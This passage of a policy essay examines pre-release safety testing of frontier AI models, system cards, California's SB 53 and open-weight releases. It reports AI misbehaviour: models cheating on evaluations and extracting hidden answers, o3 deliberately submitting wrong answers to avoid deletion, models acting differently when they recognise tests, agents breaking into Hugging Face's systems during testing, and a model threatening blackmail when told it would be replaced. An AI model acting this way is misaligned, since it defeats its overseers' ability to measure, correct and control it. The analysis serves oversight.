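Testers first have to build the test, and existing tests become too easy as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking test that used serious software flaws nobody has published. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

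Testers then have to draw out what the model can do. A model that fails at a task on Monday may succeed on Thursday because someone fixed the software around it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer periods let testers design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so the developer can benefit too.

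Some of the most informative tests take a long time no matter how many engineers a company assigns to them. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that studies of whether a model helps people carry out a harmful task need human subjects and are hard to fit in before a release. A trial with 1,000 people in each group, the size needed to settle the invented biology example, cannot be done in a week.

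Finally, testers need time with the version the company will sell. If a last round of training changes the model's behaviour, results from an earlier checkpoint may no longer hold.

### The chance of finding a hidden capability

As a rough illustration, suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability that takes testers eight weeks to find on average, and that their chance of finding it is the same every week until they do. The probability that they find it within *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/8), which is 12 percent for one week, 39 percent for four weeks and 96 percent for 26 weeks. It would be about 7 percent for the three working days that the UK institute had with Opus 4.6.

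The eight-week figure is hypothetical, and real searches are less regular. Testers find obvious problems early but may lose days to setup. If setup takes three working days, a one-week test leaves two days for searching, and the chance of finding the problem falls to about 5 percent.

By the same arithmetic, finding nothing in a short test is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Suppose experts put the chance that the model has such a capability at 10 percent before testing. If testers find nothing, the chance falls to 8.9 percent after one week, 6.3 percent after four weeks and 0.4 percent after 26. On these assumptions, testing for the guideline's 20 days is clearly better than testing for a week, but testers would still miss the capability more often than not.

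### The case for short tests

Developers can reply that weeks are a poor measure of effort. If automation lets testers search four times as fast, they have the same 39 percent chance of finding the capability in one week that they used to have in four. But automated tests are probably best at repeating checks that someone has already designed, and nobody has found the capability in this example before.

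Developers can also start testing before the final version is ready. Seven weeks of testing earlier versions and one week of testing the final version raise the chance of finding a capability to 63 percent, if the capability was present from the start. If it emerged in the last round of training, only the final week counts and the chance is still 12 percent. The developer's defence therefore depends on how much the model changed near the end, which the developer's records should show.

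A related argument for short testing is that most new models differ little from their predecessors. After two weeks of testing, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement for the threats it studied, partly because it saw no risky changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could act on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks. If the previous model was safe enough and the new one is nearly the same, a short test can reasonably concentrate on the differences. Charnock and colleagues also think that basic access for outsiders might suit a minor update.

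But small improvements from one model to the next add up quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. In November 2025 it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven months later its most conservative estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, roughly four times as long, although METR does not consider that figure reliable. A developer that justifies each short test by comparing the model with the previous one should sometimes compare it with the last model it tested at length.

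Staged access limits how many people can misuse a model before its problems are found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released the model to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A stage that lasts only days will miss most problems that take weeks to find.

Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. OpenAI gave a model built for very long tasks to a limited group of its own staff, monitored it, and saw unwanted behaviour that the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that it must also be able to pause a model or roll it back. This is good evidence for monitoring, but it is also evidence that the tests were inadequate for that model, and more time might have produced better ones.

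Delay also harms people outside the company. Users wait longer for a better product, and security teams wait longer for a tool that could find flaws before attackers do. A rival's model may already be on sale by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 about two months apart in 2026, so three more weeks of testing would have filled a substantial part of that gap. Charnock and colleagues add that developers have to assign staff to supervise outside testers, and that longer tests can interfere with release schedules.

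The developer can avoid much of the downside of longer testing by giving outside testers access earlier instead of launching later. The testers would spend most of their time on unfinished versions, then have a few days at the end to repeat the important tests on the final one.

### Models that recognise or game tests

Some people who want stronger testing doubt that more testing time before release would help much. They can point to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which could not produce a usable measurement even though METR had better access than outsiders often get. METR had the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

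GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of a task, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
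|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It based that judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. With more time, METR could presumably have repaired the faulty tasks and rerun them to get a more reliable score, but the next model might find new loopholes.

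A model that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. It worked out the right answers but submitted wrong ones. When the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

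Newer figures suggest that models often behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

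If the AI recognises four tests in five and hides the capability in each of them, the average search in the detection model takes 40 weeks instead of eight. Four weeks of testing would then find the capability about 10 percent of the time, and 26 weeks about 48 percent. An AI that recognised every test could hide the capability however long testing lasted. In that case, testers would gain more from examining its internals, or from using tests it cannot distinguish from real use, than from another month of testing.

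METR reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR. A later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before a release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Harm before release

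Another reason for doubt is that a dangerous model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

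Developers have begun to move that way. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

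These are good arguments for starting earlier and looking deeper, but they don't show that a short test at the end is enough. A member of the public who wants help with a biological weapon usually gets the model on release day, so the last weeks before release still matter for preventing such misuse. Evaluators who have followed a model for months could also use a final week far better than a team seeing it for the first time.

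### Access can be short in other ways

Twenty days of testing can be less useful than five if testers have too little access to the model. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Charnock and colleagues find that outside testers often cannot examine a model's internals and can only send it questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gives some testers more access, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

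The testing period may also cover only one danger. METR used its ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 mainly to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It did not assess whether the model had good or bad intentions, or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give outside testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's contracts require testers to submit publications for its approval. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of the GPT-5.6 report, but that the company could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

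Deeper access does not solve the problem. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. A supervisor with legal powers could read the redacted evidence and would not depend on anyone's goodwill.

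### Applying the four standards

No authority has ruled on a testing period. The table below applies the four standards to an invented case in which outside testers have one week to test a model and find nothing alarming, and the developer releases it on schedule.

| Standard | Small update | Substantially new model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | No finding if the developer ran every test it promised | The same, but an MRA if it skipped an important one |
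| Common practice | No finding | Observation, unless the developer can justify the short period |
| Added risk | No finding | No finding, or an observation that the test was too weak |
| Proof of safety | No finding if the previous safety case still holds | Observation, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer |

Under the commitments standard, the length of a test matters only if the developer promised a length, or promised tests that need more time than it allowed. By that standard, the most serious complaint of April 2025 was that OpenAI had reportedly not run special misuse tests on newer models. Today a large developer that skipped tests promised in its framework would breach California's SB 53, which could support an MRA. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU Code, so an examiner could count the 20 business days among their commitments. Because the Code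 qualifies that period with the word "most", a developer that allowed ten days would have to explain why, and might have a good reason.

Common practice is harder to interpret, because companies do less than the written standards recommend. A developer that gives outside testers a week can point to several competitors that did the same. Under *Bolitho* it would also need a reason, such as "the model is a small step", which METR has accepted. That reason isn't available for a substantially new model. The examiner could also ask, following *Hooper*, whether the whole industry has neglected a precaution that would impose little burden. Delaying release by three weeks would be a burden, but giving testers an earlier checkpoint three weeks sooner would be much less of one, so a developer that failed to do so would be easier to criticise.

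After a weak test, an examiner who looks for added risk has little evidence to judge and would do best to ask for a stronger test. An examiner who requires proof of safety would give little weight to the week of testing that found nothing, because in the example above it lowered the chance of a hidden capability only from 10 to 8.9 percent. The developer would need other evidence, such as safeguards that work even if the model has the capability.

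Unless the law shifts the burden of proof, an examiner who wanted to issue an MRA for the short testing period itself would also need to link it to a catastrophe. The examiner might be able to do so if the previous model had come close to a danger threshold and the developer launched a much stronger one without finishing the relevant test.

### Days or coverage

Anyone can check compliance with a rule that sets a minimum number of testing days, the developer knows the number in advance, and a manager in a hurry cannot argue with it. But a developer could comply by giving testers 20 days with a slow connection and an outdated checkpoint. The rule would also delay a trivial update for as long as a major new model.

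A supervisor would do better to judge which dangers the testers examined, how hard they tried, and whether the results apply to the version on sale. The 20 business days could serve as a presumption, so that a developer that allowed less for a substantially new model would have to show why its tests were still complete. For comparison, the voluntary federal review gives the government up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 weekdays.

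Coverage can mislead, because the developer usually writes the list of dangers and can test for every item while missing a danger nobody thought of. The main protection is time for unplanned exploration, so the examiner should ask how much of the week testers could spend as they chose.

To defend a one-week test, a developer would need records made before the launch, while the outcome was still open. They should include:

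- what changed since the last model that had a thorough test, and the evidence that the change is small
- a dated list of the versions tested, with any training done after the last of them
- the tests planned at the start, including those that testers dropped or did not finish, and why
- what access outsiders had, including usage limits and versions without refusals
- how the results change if testers count suspected cheating differently, and what they did about test awareness
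- every request for more time, who refused it, and what result would have delayed the launch

An examiner would often learn the most from the last item. The Dutch central bank looks for this kind of evidence when it reconstructs a board's decision.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the examiner would start with the experiments that Apollo did not have time to develop. The examiner would find little to criticise if the records showed that Anthropic's own staff or another tester had investigated the same questions. If nobody had, the examiner would ask whether Apollo requested more time, how Anthropic responded, and why the launch could not wait. If Anthropic had no good answer, it could expect at least an observation.

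## Releases without a system card

Outsiders know how little time testers had with Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic reported it in the model's system card. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI released models without a system card. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released another without one in July 2026, six months after California began requiring a report at launch for models above its computing threshold.

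### What a full card contains

Companies have never settled on one format for system cards, but they have agreed on some of the contents. In July 2023 Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major release that went beyond the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote what Google agreed to include: the safety tests it ran (including tests for dangerous capabilities, where disclosure was responsible), the model's significant limitations, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

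A full card also connects the results to the developer's safety framework. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its internal safety group had reviewed the tests and decided that neither model reached the framework's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under xAI's framework.

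A reader can use a card like these to check whether the developer skipped a promised test and to compare the model with its predecessor. To help readers interpret the numbers, OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 card that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it ran some tests without the product's outer safeguards and chose cases that existing models handled badly. But a reader cannot tell from a card whether the developer ran its tests competently or left out an embarrassing one.

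### The disputed releases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025 and advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card on 16 April. Google's policy was to publish technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that one governance expert called the card "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

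That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

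OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never planned to publish a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks, although GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models at programming. Some safety results were available by May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 on one standard jailbreak test but did well on jailbreak prompts written by people.

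xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and did not answer questions about whether a card existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The company seemed to improve after that. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes similar tests before release.

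Axios reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Forkast's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) noted that the model had no card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and was revised on 20 July. Its stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and it opens with many pages of coding results. It also reports tests on hacking, biology and jailbreaks but, unlike the Grok 4.20 card, never mentions the company's safety framework. It describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

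A less obvious case is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had described GPT-5's pro version as the same model set to use more parallel computing on each question. If that is also true of GPT-5.4 Pro, one card could reasonably cover both. But the extra computing can improve performance, and OpenAI ran separate biology tests on GPT-5's pro version because the model was already near a danger threshold.

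| Release | Launch | Card | Developer's reason | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Still experimental | Late and thin |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not a frontier model | Missing, but arguably not required |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | No reply to questions | Late |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | For GPT-5.4 Thinking only | Same underlying model (as OpenAI said of GPT-5) | Arguably not required |
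| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | None in the card | Late and thin |

Critics also complained that OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool came weeks late and that Meta's card for Llama 4 was too short.

### California's transparency report

Until 2026, these disputes were about voluntary promises. Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a frontier developer must now publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

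Every frontier developer must provide seven basic items, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, OpenAI links to its list of languages, its usage policies and its help page.

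The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm ZwillGen, warns companies against redacting so much that the report stops being useful.

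As with safety frameworks, the law sets no standard for the assessment itself, so a short summary of a weak assessment could be lawful. Before the bill passed, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

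### The terms a dispute would turn on

OpenAI's reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card would not matter under SB 53. The law uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, regardless of whether the company sells a better model. If GPT-4.1 was below that threshold, OpenAI would not have owed a report.

A model with new weights and a new name is clearly "new", but a "pro" version is harder to classify. The law counts training operations, which suggests that a model is its weights and that changing a setting does not create a new model. But the committee defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that generates outputs, and a critic could argue that the setting is part of that system.

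The law largely lets developers define "substantially modified", but they must describe in their frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a report. A developer could set a high threshold, whereas a stricter reading would require a report whenever a change could alter the risk assessment. Companies' behaviour gives the stricter reading some support. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, yet SpaceXAI published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* on the model's release date, 12 August. OpenAI likewise published a separate card for its August update to GPT-5.6. Publishing a card does not amount to admitting that the law required one, but these examples would make it harder for a competitor to argue that a similar update was too small to need a report.

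"Deploying" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A public preview meets that definition, even if the company calls it experimental. So does a staged launch to a few paying customers, although a developer would have a stronger argument that it had not deployed the model if the outsiders had it mainly for testing. The committee's definitions do not depend on where a developer is based, so a Chinese company that trained a model above the threshold and published its weights could also owe a report, though California might struggle to enforce the duty.

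The next table applies two readings of SB 53 to the five releases, as if the law had been in force throughout and every model had exceeded 10^26 operations. On the narrow reading, deployment begins at general availability, a model is its weights, and the developer decides which changes are substantial. On the broad reading, deployment begins when the public first gets access, and any change that could affect the risk assessment is substantial.

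| Release | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not late, because the card came before general availability | Violation |
| GPT-4.1 | No violation if OpenAI's framework treated it as a minor change to an older model | Violation |
| Grok 4 | Violation | Violation |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No violation | Violation if the extra computing could change the risk assessment |
| Grok 4.5 | Violation | Violation |

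The broad reading of "deploying" is much closer to the statutory definition. Under the narrow reading, a company could postpone its report for as long as it labeled the product a "preview".

The question is hypothetical for the 2025 releases but real for Grok 4.5, and no authority has ruled on it. SpaceXAI would have a defence if the model fell below the threshold, or if the company had published the required information elsewhere on its website by 8 July. Even if the card had been published on time, it would not have been enough by itself, because it lacks a release date, a list of supported languages and a way to contact the company, and does not mention any outside assessment of catastrophic risk.

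Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's training compute crosses the threshold. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI revealed that training Grok 4 took more than ten times the processing power of its predecessor, but that multiple does not establish the total, which a supervisor could ask xAI to provide.

### A paperwork lapse, or missing evidence?

Those who see a missing system card as a minor problem point out that publishing a document does not make a model safer. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Hendrycks said xAI had tested Grok 4. If they were right, the public still had the protection of testing and lacked only a description of the tests. Companies also write their own cards, so a careless company can write a reassuring one.

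They add that detail can help attackers, who would like to know which safeguards failed, and rivals, who would like to know how a company builds its models. xAI made the argument about rivals in court against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, objecting to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The argument looks even weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

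The opposing view is that outsiders cannot tell an unpublished assessment from one that never took place. After xAI launched Grok 4, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its rival Anthropic, said, "One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared Google's approach to selling a car or a plane before looking into its safety.

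A missing system card is stronger evidence that a model was not properly assessed when more careful developers publish on time. Suppose that developers properly assess 90 of every 100 models before release and publish a card on time for 80 percent of those 90. That leaves 18 assessed models without a card. If the 10 unassessed models have no card either, 10 of the 28 models without one, or 36 percent, were not properly assessed. If a law then raised on-time publication to 95 percent of assessed models, only 4.5 assessed models would lack a card, and the share would rise to 69 percent. These figures are invented, and a dishonest developer could publish a false card. But the example suggests that a missing card should raise more suspicion now than it did in 2025, because a careful company has a stronger reason to publish on time.

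A late card also raises the question of what managers read before approving the release, if the company finished writing up its results three weeks later. They may have had a good internal summary. An outsider can't know, but an examiner could ask to see it.

### Do cards expose faults?

System cards have exposed faults, though the evidence consists of individual cases. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy that set a limit of 50 percent on a test of dishonesty. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose card listed a score of 71.9 percent. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the breach. xAI argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern because people would mostly use the model for coding. Outsiders found the breach because xAI published the number, but writing the card had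 not stopped xAI from releasing the model.

The two versions of the Grok 4.5 system card show the kind of problem readers can catch in a published card. In the first, SpaceXAI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, because the model had refused to do the test. Grok 4.5 led the comparison with 80.4 percent. In the revision, SpaceXAI used figures from its competitors' cards where it could. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1 percent, and two newly added models scored higher than Grok 4.5.

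The revision also appears to contain a new mistake. It lowers Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, from 85.3 to 38.4 percent, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8 to 40.7. The new numbers match the two models' scores on RelBench, an unrelated test that uses databases, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers.

A more important change for safety concerns how SpaceXAI described a test of hazardous biological knowledge. It first said the test was run with safeguards on, and later said they were off, but Grok 4.5's score was 90.9 percent in both versions. A score with safeguards on could understate what the model knows, so an examiner would want the test logs.

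Outside findings are harder to put in context without a system card. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI sells security testing, so it had an interest in finding problems, and OpenAI had published no card to compare the result with.

Candid cards can also influence policy. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described an experiment in which the model, when told it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. The California committee cited the card in its analysis of SB 53. A cynical developer might conclude that candour invites regulation, but customers may give developers a reason to publish. Osmani, an engineer who reviewed Grok 4.5 soon after launch, praised its coding but wrote that published safeguards would make the reasons to use it "a lot stronger".

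It is much less clear whether cards make developers more careful before release, because none of these cases shows what the developer would have done without having to write one.

### Transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, comes closest to a systematic measure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 37 in October 2023, when the index covered ten developers. The average rose to 58 in 2024, with 14 developers, and fell to 40 in 2025, with 13.

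*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) interprets the fall as a deterioration, but that is probably too simple because the test also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The group of companies changed too. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba received their first scores in 2025, so the index cannot show whether they have become more or less open.

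The index also covers matters far from safety testing, such as the wages companies pay for data labour, so a low score does not mean that a company publishes poor system cards. It finds that companies are most secretive about their training data and the computing power used to train their models. This matters for SB 53 because computing power determines whether the law requires a report at all.

### Applying the four standards

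Under the bank rule, a missing system card could be a low-priority gap in documentation or a substantive violation of law. A substantive violation can support a matter requiring attention (MRA). The classification depends partly on whether the supervisor has seen the unpublished assessment. The table applies the four standards to a large developer that releases a substantially new model covered by SB 53 without a system card.

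| Standard | The supervisor has read a sound assessment finished before release | The developer cannot produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Observation for one short delay, MRA for repeated or long ones | MRA |
| Common practice | Observation | Observation, or an MRA if the examiner can link the missing tests to a foreseeable catastrophe |
| Added risk | No finding | Observation that the developer should run the tests |
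| Proof of safety | No finding | Observation, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer |

Failure to publish a card is itself a possible ground for an MRA only under the commitments standard. Under that standard, a supervisor would make no finding on GPT-4.1 if the model fell below the legal threshold and OpenAI had not promised a card for it. Under common practice, OpenAI could argue that a weaker model needs less documentation. That argument addresses risk and would probably satisfy *Bolitho*. Google's "experimental" label would not, because a preview poses much the same risk to the public as a finished product.

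A supervisor who has not seen the assessment should ask for it before choosing a column, and set a short deadline. Officials without a supervisor's routine access, such as California's attorney general, have to rely more on the public system card. Enforcing the publication date is one of the few ways they can find out whether an assessment exists.

Even a fully satisfied supervisor should not waive the system card. Customers need it to decide where to use the model, and outside researchers need it to decide what to test, because neither group can read the supervisor's confidential files.

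Grok 4.5 would be a close case. If SB 53 applied and SpaceXAI had published nothing else by 8 July, the company broke the law for at least six days. The six-week delay with Grok 4 came before the law, so it would not make this a repeated violation. If SpaceXAI could produce a sound assessment completed before the launch, an examiner might reasonably make only an observation and ask for the missing items. If the company finished the assessment only between 8 and 14 July, people were using the model before anyone had the results, and that would justify an MRA.

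## Releasing the weights of capable models

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, because other people will have copied the file and nobody can make them all delete it. A system card, by contrast, can be corrected after publication. SpaceXAI published Grok 4.5's system card six days late and corrected it the following week.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can ban customers who misuse the model. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it had banned others too. A developer cannot ban someone who runs a published model on a private machine, and usually won't know that the person exists.

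Further training can remove a published model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of training, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques meant to make safeguards tamper-proof. Sometimes an attacker needs no training and can just repeat the request. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused its hacking tasks, so the testers repeated the refused tasks a few times.

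Licences don't solve the problem either, because criminals have no reason to comply with them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, requires some businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement. A cloud company will probably comply with that requirement.

Developers can lose control of closed models too, since thieves can steal weights and users can find jailbreaks. But the developer can often respond, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it trained a new filter for Fable 5.

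### Why the ruling must come before release

Suppose testers miss a capability that helps criminals cause $10 million of damage a month. If the developer of a closed model notices after two months and blocks it, the damage comes to $20 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for three years, the damage comes to $360 million, 18 times as much. These figures are invented, and defences would improve over three years, but the same testing mistake would still cause much more damage if the weights were public.

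A matter requiring attention (MRA) can correct little after an open-weight release. The developer can improve its procedures for the next model, but it can do nothing about the copies people already have. Formal enforcement has the same limit. An order to stop would come too late, though a fine might deter other developers.

The bank rule works badly here because it doesn't allow an MRA for an imminent violation. If a developer were about to publish weights in breach of its own safety framework, the examiner would have to wait for the breach, and by then nobody could correct it. The examiner could still call the decision to publish imprudent, but would have to show that it could reasonably be expected to lead to a catastrophe. A legislature that adapts the bank rule to AI should let supervisors act on a planned breach that the developer could not undo.

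The supervisor would also need advance notice and the power to delay a release, which New York's DIGIT lacks. Developers often offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights, which would give a supervisor time to act. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes could only report what they found, but a supervisor with power over Moonshot could have used the same 11 days to reach a ruling.

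### The case for publishing weights

Many users want open weights because nobody can take them back. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks. A company running an open model on its own machines would have kept its access. AISI lists this dependability as a benefit of open models, along with privacy, because users don't have to send data back to the developer.

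Researchers also benefit, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires direct access to weights. Open models can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices help attackers as well as students and small companies.

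Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it analysed the attack. The company first sent its logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then analysed the logs with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with open models before the two companies' teams made contact.

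Willison thinks restrictions on commercial models may be making people less safe. Closed developers could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. But a victim that hadn't registered would lose time during an attack, and some victims would not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

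AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was still good enough for Hugging Face. The episode is therefore strong evidence for publishing capable models, but much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable ones.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, goes further, saying the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

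### The case against

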